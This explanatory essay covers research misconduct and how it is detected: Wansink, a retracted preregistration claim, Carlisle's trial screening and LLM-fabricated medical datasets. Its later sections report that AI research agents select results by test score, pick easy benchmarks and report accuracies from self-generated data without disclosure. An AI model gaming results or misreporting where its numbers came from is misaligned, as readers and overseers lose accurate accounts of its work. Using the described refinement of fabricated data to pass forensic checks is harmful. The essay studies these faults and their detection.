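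Wansink responded to the findings point by point in a statement that Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was “no fraud, no intentional misreporting”* (2018) reprints in full. He denied fraud but admitted giving the wrong ages for the preschool children in two papers and making some typing mistakes among the thousands of numbers he had published. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Former Professor Wansink Clarifies University Investigation* (2018) also reported his denial. He had earlier defended the lab's methods as "what exploratory research is all about" and pointed out that an independent lab had confirmed the basic findings of the pizza papers.

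Exploratory research is legitimate and often produces hypotheses worth testing. But readers need to know that a result came from exploration, so they can treat it as a suggestion until it is tested on new data. As in LaCour's case, independent confirmation would support the claim but not the original evidence for it. Wansink told Lee that his team had discovered the error about the children's ages only the week before, but his emails showed that he and his collaborators had been calling the children preschoolers months earlier.

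Wansink may have believed his statistical methods were sound. In March 2017 he told a reporter that he had never heard of p-hacking before the controversy, and he probably wouldn't have boasted about what he was doing on a blog if he had known it was wrong. Brown, who had spent more than a year examining the lab's papers, thought its behaviour was "probably quite typical of what goes on in a lot of labs".

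Cornell did not publish its full report. According to WEOS's *Cornell finds laboratory head falsified data*, what the university released listed data falsification, which Brown called about as serious as scientific misconduct gets. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether this referred to the children's ages, the statistics or something else. Undisclosed p-hacking arguably fits the definition of falsification, because it omits results and leaves a false impression of the rest. But p-hacking was common enough in psychology and related fields that many researchers would have objected to calling it falsification.

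### A preregistered study of replication

Preregistration is meant to solve this problem. Before collecting data, researchers deposit their hypotheses, measures and planned analyses in a registry that records the date. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. If the paper reports the only test in the plan, a p-value of 0.03 means that a result at least as extreme would occur about 3% of the time if there were no effect.

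In 2023 Nature Human Behaviour published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, which seemed to show that preregistration and similar practices make findings more replicable. Over five years, four laboratories proposed 16 new effects. The laboratory that discovered each effect ran a confirmatory test with about 1,500 people, and then all four laboratories repeated the study with equally large samples. Of the 64 replications, 55 (86%) were significant in the expected direction, and the effects were about as large as in the confirmatory tests. Earlier projects had replicated only about half of published findings. The paper attributed the high rate to "rigour-enhancing" practices: confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and openness about methods.

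Its authors, listed in the record of the *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues), knew the dangers of p-hacking well. They included Leif Nelson of Data Colada and Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science and had described the work in Wansink's emails as "not science" but "storytelling". The paper stated that its authors had preregistered all the analyses, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole.

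### Comparing the paper with its plans

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer (2024) compared that statement with the plans. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they report that replicability was not the project's original outcome of interest and that the project's researchers had not preregistered their analyses of it, despite claiming to have done so. The original plan was to test whether merely investigating an effect scientifically could make it shrink.

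The published paper still contained parts of that earlier study. For half of the 16 effects, the researchers had hidden the results from the laboratories until every replication was finished, to test whether knowing the results changed later ones. The paper called this a manipulation "of secondary interest". It found that hiding the results made no difference and that effects did not decline over successive replications. These findings answered the project's original question, but the paper's title and main argument were about something else.

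Bak-Coleman and Devezer also criticized how the paper measured replicability. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Of course its preregistered. Just give me a sec*, explains that they found three departures from earlier definitions. For example, the paper's 86% rate was calculated by counting every significant replication as a success, even for three effects that had not been significant in their own confirmatory tests. Without those three effects, the rate is 47 of 52, or 90%. If a replication succeeds only when it agrees with the confirmatory test, significant or not, the rate from the paper's counts is 51 of 64, or 80%.

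The rate is high under all three rules, so this choice did not create the result the way Wansink's search could have created his. The individual confirmatory tests and replications had their own preregistered plans, and the samples were large. The effects are probably mostly real.

The paper's explanation for the high rate is much weaker. An earlier version of the critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), objected that the study could not support a causal claim. All four laboratories used the recommended practices, so there was no comparison group. The laboratories also chose which of their pilot findings to put forward, so they may have picked effects that were easy to replicate. The authors tried to rule this out by showing that neither researchers nor the public could predict the results particularly well, but an effect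 that is hard to predict can still be easy to replicate.

According to Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) reproduces part of the retraction notice. The journal's concerns included misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, a lack of preregistration for the analyses supporting the claim in the paper's title, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

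The authors replied that the misstatement was not deliberate, which is plausible. They had preregistered dozens of individual studies, and after five years they could easily have assumed that the plans covered the whole project. It would also be odd to deceive readers about plans that anyone can look up. But readers were misled about the evidence either way, and intent can't be determined from the plans any more than it could from Gino's spreadsheet.

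### What a dated plan can prove

The authors had shared the data, analysis code and materials for each study, which is more than most artifact reviewers receive. Rerunning the code would have given 55 successes out of 64. The false statement was about when the authors chose that number as their main result, and the code would not have shown when they made that choice.

The paper passed peer review with the false statement in it, and Bak-Coleman and Devezer discovered the mismatch between the preregistered plans and the paper only after publication. A statement that a study was preregistered is just another claim by the authors until someone compares the plan with the paper.

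The registry's date shows when the researchers filed the plan, but not whether they had already looked at the data. A researcher could also file several plans and cite the one that worked, or write a plan so vague that almost any analysis would fit it. A reviewer would therefore need to know when data collection began, which survey software usually records automatically, and whether the same group had registered other plans for the study, which a registry search may reveal.

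An artifact reviewer could manage to compare one plan with one paper, and would probably find it easier than getting unfamiliar software to run. The comparison would catch both honest and deliberate discrepancies, and authors could correct them before publication. The pizza study had no plan to compare. The record of that search was in private emails, which became public only because Wansink had written about the search on his blog, some of his co-authors worked at public universities, and a reporter asked for their emails.

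## Carlisle's screening of submitted trials

All the cases described so far came to light because somebody grew suspicious, so we can't tell from them how often authors manipulate data or how much each check misses. An editor who examined every submitted paper would have a better idea. John Carlisle, a consultant anaesthetist in Torquay and an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, came close.

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reported on the 526 randomized controlled trials that authors sent to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. In such a trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment. He found false data in 73 trials (14%) and judged 43 (8%) to be "zombies", his word for trials with fatal flaws. How much he found depended on whether he had individual patient data, meaning a spreadsheet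 with a row for each patient:

| | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

### How Carlisle read a spreadsheet

Carlisle was already known for a test that needs only a paper's summary table. Chance decides who joins which group, so the groups' average ages and weights before treatment should differ by a predictable amount. Groups that are too alike or too different are suspicious. In 2012 he applied the test to one researcher's trials, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

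At Anaesthesia, the summary test missed most of the trials with false data. With a threshold of p < 0.01, it flagged 25 of the 526 trials, when about five would be expected by chance. Only 12 of those 25 were among the 73 trials with false data. A typical paper reported five variables measured before treatment, whereas the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells.

Carlisle coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that repeats stood out. He plotted the columns in the order the authors had supplied to look for recurring sequences of numbers, and used simulations to estimate how often such repeats would arise by chance. He examined the digits after the decimal point separately. He also recalculated the averages and statistical tests, and compared the trial with its protocol and with the authors' earlier papers.

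In one file of 536 rows and 91 columns, Carlisle saw the copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. Three trials by another group had some patients in common, but with a different age, height or weight in each file. He noticed this only when he opened the three spreadsheets together while writing his paper.

Carlisle counted material duplicated from published work, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, whether or not the authors knew about them. The 44% therefore includes honest errors. Anaesthesia published two of the trials after working with their authors to correct what the editors took to be minor, unintentional mistakes.

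He called a trial a zombie if it had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it. He set no numerical threshold and acknowledged that the label was his opinion. In his view, the researchers behind these trials had compromised science "by lying or being incompetent", so even the 26% does not measure how often data were fabricated.

### Selection and the seven countries

The 44% and 2% figures can't be fairly compared directly, because Carlisle did not choose at random which authors to ask for data. Until March 2019 he asked only when something looked wrong, and obtained 16 spreadsheets from 314 trials. After that, the journal routinely asked authors from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked for data from any trial it had provisionally accepted (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall,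 2024, *Risk of bias and problematic trials*).

Requesting spreadsheets on suspicion explains very little of the gap in false data found between trials with and without them. In the last year of screening, Carlisle found false data in 59 of 137 trials with spreadsheets (43%) and two of 75 without (3%), almost the same as the overall rates.

A fairer comparison takes every trial from the seven countries, with or without a spreadsheet, before and after the change in policy. Carlisle's published counts by country make this possible:

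| Trials from the seven countries | Before March 2019 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 184 | 126 |
| With a spreadsheet | 13 (7%) | 108 (86%) |
| False data | 12 (7%) | 50 (40%) |
| Zombie | 8 (4%) | 34 (27%) |

The rate of false data that Carlisle found rose about sixfold when the journal began asking nearly everyone for spreadsheets of their data. Authors in these countries probably did not suddenly start submitting false data that much more often. Carlisle may have become more vigilant, but in his statistical model, trials from the later period were no more likely to have false data after he adjusted for whether he had a spreadsheet.

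The choice of countries matters more for estimating a worldwide rate. In the final year Carlisle also had 29 spreadsheets from other countries, and 12 (41%) contained false data, close to the 44% for the seven countries. But he called only one of the 29 a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108. Authors elsewhere may fabricate less or hide it better. Many of the 29 trials may also have been close to acceptance, after referees had rejected the worst. Or Carlisle may have judged the same flaws more harshly in trials from countries he distrusted.

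### One assessor and no answer key

Carlisle himself noted that he knew who the authors were and where they worked, and that he was less inclined to believe a trial if the same people had already submitted a zombie trial. Nobody repeated his assessments without that knowledge.

Bias of this kind could easily explain some of the difference between countries, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between trials with and without spreadsheets. To bring the 44% down to 2%, Carlisle would have had to be wrong about all but two or three of the 67 trials. Even if he was wrong about half of them, the rate with spreadsheets would still be more than ten times the rate without.

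A bigger worry is that honest data also contain oddities, and a file with thousands of cells offers thousands of chances to find one. Carlisle had no set of spreadsheets known to be genuine, so he could not say how often his methods raise false alarms. He did not need such a set to judge long copied blocks of patient records, which do not occur by chance, although a clerical accident could produce them. An unusual pattern of digits is much weaker evidence.

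Outside confirmation was rare. In one case, the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another, the journal had asked an institution to investigate a zombie trial it had already published, and was still waiting for the result more than a year later. Carlisle also recalled that his summary test had earlier led to the retraction of PREDIMED, a famous nutrition trial whose false data had an innocent cause. He listed it as the one exception among cases he otherwise attributed to deceit.

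Carlisle also missed things. He spent hours editing the trial with the student's invented data and noticed the repeated sequences only at its fourth revision. In *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, the editorial that accompanied the study, Ioannidis (2020) argued that Carlisle had caught only clumsy manipulation, such as large blocks pasted across a spreadsheet, and that more skilful manipulators would have escaped.

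Carlisle's study is therefore strong evidence that editors who see only the manuscript miss most of the false data an experienced reader can find. It could overestimate or underestimate how many authors fabricate data.

### How many zombies would pass a recalculation

Bramley and colleagues later reviewed 209 of the trials from the last year. They relied on Carlisle's judgements, so their review is not an independent replication, but they recorded what kind of problem he had found in each trial. They classed 62 trials as concerning, of which 35 were "problematic", their term for zombies. All 35 had come with individual patient data.

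Judging roughly from these counts, recalculating the results from the submitted spreadsheets would probably have missed 21 (60%) of the 35 problematic trials. Of the 35, 33 had false data in the spreadsheet, but only 14 had false results, meaning that the reported numbers were impossible or did not match a reanalysis. Among the 103 other trials with spreadsheets, 13 had false results, so 87% would have passed the same check. Problematic trials made up 25% of all trials with spreadsheets and would have made up 19% of those that passed.

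Recalculation would have helped a little, because some zombie trials also contained careless arithmetic errors. A reviewer could not have rerun the authors' code, since none of the 209 manuscripts provided any.

Other routine checks did no better. About 93% of the ordinary trials and 94% of the problematic ones were preregistered. Bramley and colleagues also assessed all 62 concerning trials with a standard risk-of-bias tool. It rated 34% of the problematic trials as high risk, compared with 44% of those with milder faults.

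### Larger claims based on Carlisle's rates

Ioannidis called the 153 trials a "biased, select sample" and pointed out that Carlisle had not measured whether a second reader would agree with him. He nevertheless multiplied each country's rate of false data by its number of registered trials, which gave almost 90,000 false trials from the seven countries. He suggested that 200,000 to 300,000 might exist once unregistered trials were included. These totals deserve little confidence because the Egyptian rate came from seven trials and the Iranian rate from four, all sent to a single anaesthesia journal.

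Other researchers have since overstated Carlisle's results. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* describes the 26% of trials that he called zombies as "entirely fabricated". Ioannidis later gave the zombie share as 30–40% in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*.

Reviewers in other fields have also rejected many trials. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a team that applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a treatment. The team concluded that 95 of the trials (25%) should be excluded. Excluding them made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews. A trial can fail such a checklist without containing false data, so the 25% can't be directly compared with Carlisle's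 rate of trials with false data.

*Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* was more reassuring. It examined summary tables from spinal surgery trials, found no sign of widespread problems with random allocation, and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. Critics replied in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* that published data can show whether a paper has problems, but only an investigation can show whether fraud caused them. Carlisle's findings support the critics, since five in six of the trials in which he found false data had unremarkable summary tables.

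Carlisle thought journal editors should stop assuming that authors are cooperative. He wanted them to assume that submissions contain false data and begin by asking "what is the evidence that this study is not flawed?" He told Ioannidis that he spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet, and more than 24 hours on one. From June 2023 to February 2024, *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent to referees, regardless of country. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, used these requests to study how readily authors would supply the data and code.

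### Researchers paid to fabricate data

To measure false alarms, you need to know which data are genuine. In two studies described in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Chris Hartgerink and colleagues paid researchers, mostly psychologists, to invent results for well-known experiments, with a bonus for those whose fabrications were hardest to detect. For comparison, they used data they assumed were genuine from the Many Labs projects, in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same experiments and shared everything.

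In the first experiment, 39 researchers invented averages and standard deviations for studies of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In the second, 28 researchers invented results for individual participants in the Stroop task, where people name the colour in which a word is printed and are slower if the word names a different colour.

| Test | Invented data flagged | Genuine data flagged |
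|---|---|---|
| **Anchoring, summary data** | | |
| Standard deviations too similar, compared within each condition | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| Too many high p-values where no effect was expected | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 |
| Standard deviations too similar, compared across all conditions | 39 of 39 | 36 of 36 |
| **Stroop, individual data** | | |
| Uneven last digits | At most 2 of 28 | 2 of 21 |
| Unusual first digits in average response times | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 |

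The best test of the summary data missed three-quarters of the fabrications. Two of the tests flagged everything because they assumed patterns that real data of that kind do not have.

Fabrication was again easier to detect with individual data. When Hartgerink and colleagues ranked the Stroop datasets by how much their standard deviations varied, the ranking separated the invented datasets from the genuine ones perfectly. Effect size worked nearly as well, with 25 of the 28 invented datasets falling outside the range of the genuine results. But both methods relied on comparison with 21 genuine datasets from the same experiment. Under the usual rule for statistical significance, the test of standard deviations would have flagged all 49 datasets as fabricated, including the genuine ones. An editor who receives a trial of a new anaesthetic technique rarely has 21 genuine trials of it for comparison.

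These experiments suggest caution about any trial that Carlisle condemned mainly for improbable patterns. They do not give an error rate for his method, which relied heavily on finding copied material.

If fabrication is rare, many of the datasets that even a good test flags can be genuine. Hartgerink and colleagues consider a test that catches every fabricated dataset and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 2% of datasets are fabricated, only 29% of the flagged datasets will be fabricated. If the rate were 26%, Carlisle's figure for zombies, the same calculation would give 88%. An editor therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how common fabrication is before accusing anyone because of a flag. Hartgerink and colleagues advise against large-scale automatic screening of papers and recommend combining statistical tests with other evidence.

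### Datasets made by language models

Fabricators can now have a language model generate their data. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to produce data for three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. They made 12 datasets with simple prompts in November 2024 and found signs of fabrication in 103 (34%) of the 304 forensic checks they ran on them.

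Many of the flaws were basic. All 12 datasets had patients whose names did not match their recorded sex, and first visits at weekends. Nine had errors in patients' ages, and seven had last digits that repeated too often. Measurements that should be related in real patients were almost unrelated.

The team then built a custom version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding these mistakes and made 12 more datasets. Only 14 of the 304 checks (5%) found a problem, and four datasets passed as authentic. If each check wrongly flagged genuine data 5% of the time, real trials would fail checks at about the same rate as these fabricated ones.

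The refined datasets had an advantage because the team wrote the instructions after seeing which checks the first batch had failed. A forensic expert using different checks might have caught the four that passed. But a fabricator can also read the published methods, and coding agents newer than GPT-4o can write the checks and revise a file until it passes, so a determined fabricator would probably do better now.

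People also generate artificial patient records for legitimate reasons. Privacy rules often keep researchers from using real records, so Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, compared GPT-4o's output with a real database of surgical patients. As these tools get better at imitating real patients, they will also become more useful to people who fabricate data.

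The 2025 test grew out of a demonstration in November 2023, when Taloni and two colleagues used the older GPT-4 to create a fake dataset that supported a conclusion chosen in advance. Isaac Hanson reported in the trade press that the researchers found the result alarming. Matthias Wjst argued in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, that a credible dataset was much harder to produce than the news coverage implied. He later joined Taloni's team for the 2025 test.

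## Selection by test score in two AI scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two research agents that use language models to run a whole study, from the first idea to the finished paper. Both try many experiments and build on the ones that look best. The selection step has access to each experiment's results on the test data, so it can favor experiments that scored well by chance.

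Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new data. If they use the test set to choose the version, that version's test score is no longer a fair estimate. Choosing this way is a form of post-hoc selection, and Luo and colleagues compare it to p-hacking.

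### How the two systems choose a result

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University. A person supplies the research idea, and the system writes a program to test it. A language model then reads the research plan, the code and the program's output, and scores the program from 0 to 1 for how well it meets the plan. The system keeps a pool of the highest-scoring programs and continues to edit them. If a program prints its test accuracy, the scoring model reads that too.

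The AI Scientist v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, also comes up with the research idea. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe a tree search, in which each experiment can lead to several revised versions. The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components mattered. The first stage allows up to 21 experiments and the others up to 12 each. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best experiment, and the next stage starts from it.

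The system then reruns the winner with different random seeds and reports the average and spread. codepointer's *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a newsletter's reading of the code, treats these reruns (three by default) as protection against a lucky result. They protect against a lucky starting point in training, but every rerun uses the same test items, so a method that happens to suit those items will keep its advantage.

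### A task made up for the experiment

Luo and colleagues could not use a public benchmark because the language models in these systems were trained on much of the internet, which may have included the answers, so a high score might come from memorization. They also wanted to control the task's difficulty and to know the best score anyone could honestly get.

They therefore invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. Under a hidden rule, a row is labelled "accept" if it meets all of several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol, and "reject" otherwise. The research agent receives labelled rows and has to develop a method that predicts the labels of new ones.

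### Reversing the test scores

In the main experiment, each system ran complete research projects on this task while the researchers logged every trial. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They showed the five to the system's selection step ten times, for 200 trials per system.

They then ran another 200 trials with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. The reversal would not have changed the choices of a selector that ignored test scores.

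| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate before the reversal and chose it about half the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory changed less and still picked the top-ranked candidate more often than any other. Its scoring model scores each program separately against the plan, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all the candidates at once. Comparing them together may make differences in test score stand out more.

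The 200 trials came from only 20 projects, so they are not independent, although the published significance tests treat them as if they were. This matters little for The AI Scientist v2, where the change is very large. For Agent Laboratory, the rise from 1% to 10% is from two trials to 20, which a few unusual projects could have produced. The fall in the top candidate's share, from 78.5% to 43.5%, is firmer evidence.

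The reversed candidates were also strange. A method that does badly in training but very well on the test set should make a careful researcher suspect a bug, but The AI Scientist v2 often promoted it. In ordinary runs, validation and test scores mostly agree, so choosing by either would often give the same winner. The experiment therefore shows that test scores influence the choice, but it does not measure how much they inflate the results in the finished papers.

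### The best of 20 equally good methods

A simple example gives an idea of the size. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods, each of which would get 80% of all possible items right, and scores each one on its own 1,000 items. The standard error of each score, meaning its typical distance from the true 80%, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points.

Some methods will score above 80% by luck and some below. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, above the true value. The agent will typically report an accuracy of 82.4% for a method that is no better than the other 19.

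The inflation grows slowly with the number of methods and shrinks as the test set gets larger. The last row of this table uses 57 methods, the most experiments that The AI Scientist v2 could run across its four stages:

| Equally good methods tried | Average inflation, 1,000 test items | Average inflation, 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
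| 57 | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |

The paper misleads its readers because it leaves out the 19 other attempts, just as Wansink's papers left out the tests that had found nothing. This can happen without anyone intending it. The program prints its real accuracy, the selector picks the best-looking experiment, as its developers designed it to, and the writing step describes that experiment correctly. An artifact reviewer who reran the winning program on the same test set would get 82.4% again.

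The example exaggerates the problem in one respect. A real agent normally scores all its methods on the same test set, so an unusually easy set raises every score without giving any method an advantage. Selection can inflate the winning score only through items on which the methods' results differ, and the results of methods built in similar ways differ less than you might expect.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models that classify photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If the 20 methods in the example were as similar as these models, the inflation would fall from 2.4 points to about 1.5. It would also be smaller if the methods differed in quality, because the best score would then more often belong to a method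 that really was better.

In another respect the example may be too mild. Its 20 methods are fixed in advance, whereas a research agent uses the scores of earlier experiments to design later ones. According to Mania and colleagues, with *k* methods and *n* test items, the largest error to expect grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*) if the methods are fixed in advance, but can grow as fast as √(*k* / *n*) if someone uses the scores to build new methods. Going from 20 methods to 2,000 multiplies the first by about 1.6 and the second by 10.

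That worst case seems rare in practice. Other researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks that the field had reused for years, and they found that the reuse had inflated scores little or not at all. But one of those benchmarks had 50,000 images. When an agent compares dozens of methods on a few hundred items, luck has a much larger effect on which method scores best, so a claimed improvement of one or two points would be very weak evidence that the method is better.

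The usual remedy is to choose the winner by validation score and run it once on the test set. In the example, the winner's validation score would still be about 2.4 points too high, but its test score would average 80%.

### No peeking and no deliberate choice of metric

Luo and colleagues also looked for more blatant misconduct and mostly did not find it. To check whether the systems trained on test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets, and in some runs in the training set too. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a score well above that would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. They found no evidence of this in any of the 20 runs of each system.

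Kasirzadeh (2025) gave the opposite answer in a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*. The published summary of the talk also claims that the systems peek at test data during training. The paper states explicitly that neither system did, and its run-by-run results support this.

To test how the systems chose a metric, the researchers invented two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that picked its metric to make its results look good would report only the higher one.

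Agent Laboratory's choice of measures depended on which one the task description listed first. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. When the colour measure came first, the system usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 also often reported both, but in many runs it replaced them with measures nobody had asked for, such as training loss. These choices were arbitrary and could easily mislead a reader, but they did not consistently favour good results.

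The choice of benchmark was more of a problem. Luo and colleagues gave each system 20 versions of the task under meaningless names and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty, but when the researchers also showed it the best existing score on each version, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. It made these choices while planning, before it had any results of its own, so checking the finished experiments would not reveal them.

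### Results from data nobody supplied

Some scores in the peeking experiment were impossible for a different reason. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies above the ceiling, including three of 100%. In these runs, it had used only part of the supplied data or tested its method on a new dataset it had generated. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. In one, it tested on a subset and scored 71% where the ceiling was 70%. In the other, it created its own data and recorded faster training or prototyping in its log as the reason.

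Neither Agent Laboratory paper mentioned the change of data, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers left it out too. Shah also described the impossible scores to Undark for its article *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Sakana did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Reporting results from invented data as results on a real benchmark gives readers a false account of where the numbers came from, whatever the cause. If a person did this knowingly, it would be fabrication. The explanation in Agent Laboratory's log is more ordinary, since programmers often test code on small made-up data and someone in a hurry could forget to switch back. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores, but they did not test this.

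A rerun would return the same 100%, but a reviewer who read the data-loading code could find the problem. The researchers had an extra clue because they had planted the wrong labels and knew the highest score a valid method could reach. Few real benchmarks have a known limit of this kind.

### Auditing the paper alone or with logs and code

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect the four faults: unsuitable benchmarks, data leakage (test data used in training), misused metrics and post-hoc selection. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The reviewer was a language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the execution logs and all the generated code.

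It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

| Fault | Detected, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
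| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The detection rate for post-hoc selection doubled while false alarms hardly changed, probably because the auditor could now compare the reported result with the experiments the paper left out.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist v2 to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One of them, the system's best-known paper, reported that a training method had not helped. It scored well enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as agreed in advance. When they read the paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set, a fault the reviewers had not raised.

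An auditor this inaccurate could not decide cases alone. If 20% of submitted projects involved post-hoc selection, only 38% of the projects it flagged for that fault would have it. About 10% of the projects it cleared would also have the fault, which is a useful reduction from 20%, compared with 18% if the auditor had only the paper. An editor would also want to check for all four faults. If the false alarms were independent, the auditor would flag about three-quarters of completely sound projects for at least one fault.

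The published prompt for post-hoc selection may have made the auditor worse. It describes the fault correctly but ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently copied from another prompt. If the researchers used that wording in the experiment, a corrected prompt might do better. A newer model probably would too, since the auditor was one small model from 2025. Log auditors such as *RIDAR* (2026) have since appeared.

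Other features of the experiment could make the auditor look better than it is. Data leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand, editing the code and changing the logs to match. These faults may be easier to find than those a system produces itself. The auditor also knew which fault to look for in each case. The logs were complete, whereas a person hiding something could delete unsuccessful runs before submitting the logs.

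The experiment also omits the condition that matters most for artifact review, in which the auditor receives the paper and the code but no logs. An auditor could find leakage or invented data in the winning program's code, but not the discarded attempts. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for research carried out by AI systems. The logs are probably more important than the code for detecting post-hoc selection.

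### Whether later systems hide the test scores

Both systems date from early 2025, and two systems are too few to represent all research agents. The flaw is that the selection step has access to test scores. A better language model might give those scores less weight, but it would not remove the flaw. Withholding the scores from the selection step is safer, and several systems from 2026 do this.

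*AIRA_2* (2026) uses one part of the data to guide the search, a second to pick the winner after the search ends, and a third for the final test. Neither the agents nor the program that coordinates them receives the test scores. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) keeps the test set out of the agent's workspace and picks the best model without using test performance. In *Scientist World* (2026), the hidden test appears only after the system has frozen the method and made its files read-only. *TasteVal* (2026), an evaluation of how well AI systems choose experiments, uses a server that removes test scores from everything it sends to the agent making the choices.

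*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) adds the rule that once held-out results have guided a revision, they count as part of the search, and the revised method needs a new test on fresh data. Without this rule, a team could keep the search separate from the held-out test in every round and still tune its method to the test set over many rounds.

Hiding test labels is weaker protection than hiding test scores. *MELD* (2026) stores the labels where its agents cannot read them, which prevents an agent from copying the answers. But selection requires only the scores, so a system that hid the labels and returned a test score for every attempt could still select an attempt that scored well by chance.

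All these designs require someone other than the agent to hold the test set. This is easy in a benchmark, where the organizers supply the data. But The AI Scientist v2 was built for open-ended research, in which it downloads public datasets that include their test sets. An agent working this way can read the test data at any time unless its developers intercept the download.

People can also select after the agent has finished. Yamada and colleagues ran the system several times on each of three ideas and submitted the manuscript they judged best for each. They disclosed this, so readers could take the selection into account, and explained that they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper. If they had not disclosed it, the log of each submitted run would still have been complete and accurate, but none of the three would have contained any record of the other runs.

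## Coding agents asked for significant results

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 favoured good test scores without being asked to. Researchers who use general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, write their own instructions, and some will ask for a significant result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested how these agents respond to such requests. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex four published studies that had found little or no effect. They wrote eight prompts, combining two ways of framing the task with four levels of pressure. Each agent ran every prompt ten times on every study, for 640 sessions in all.

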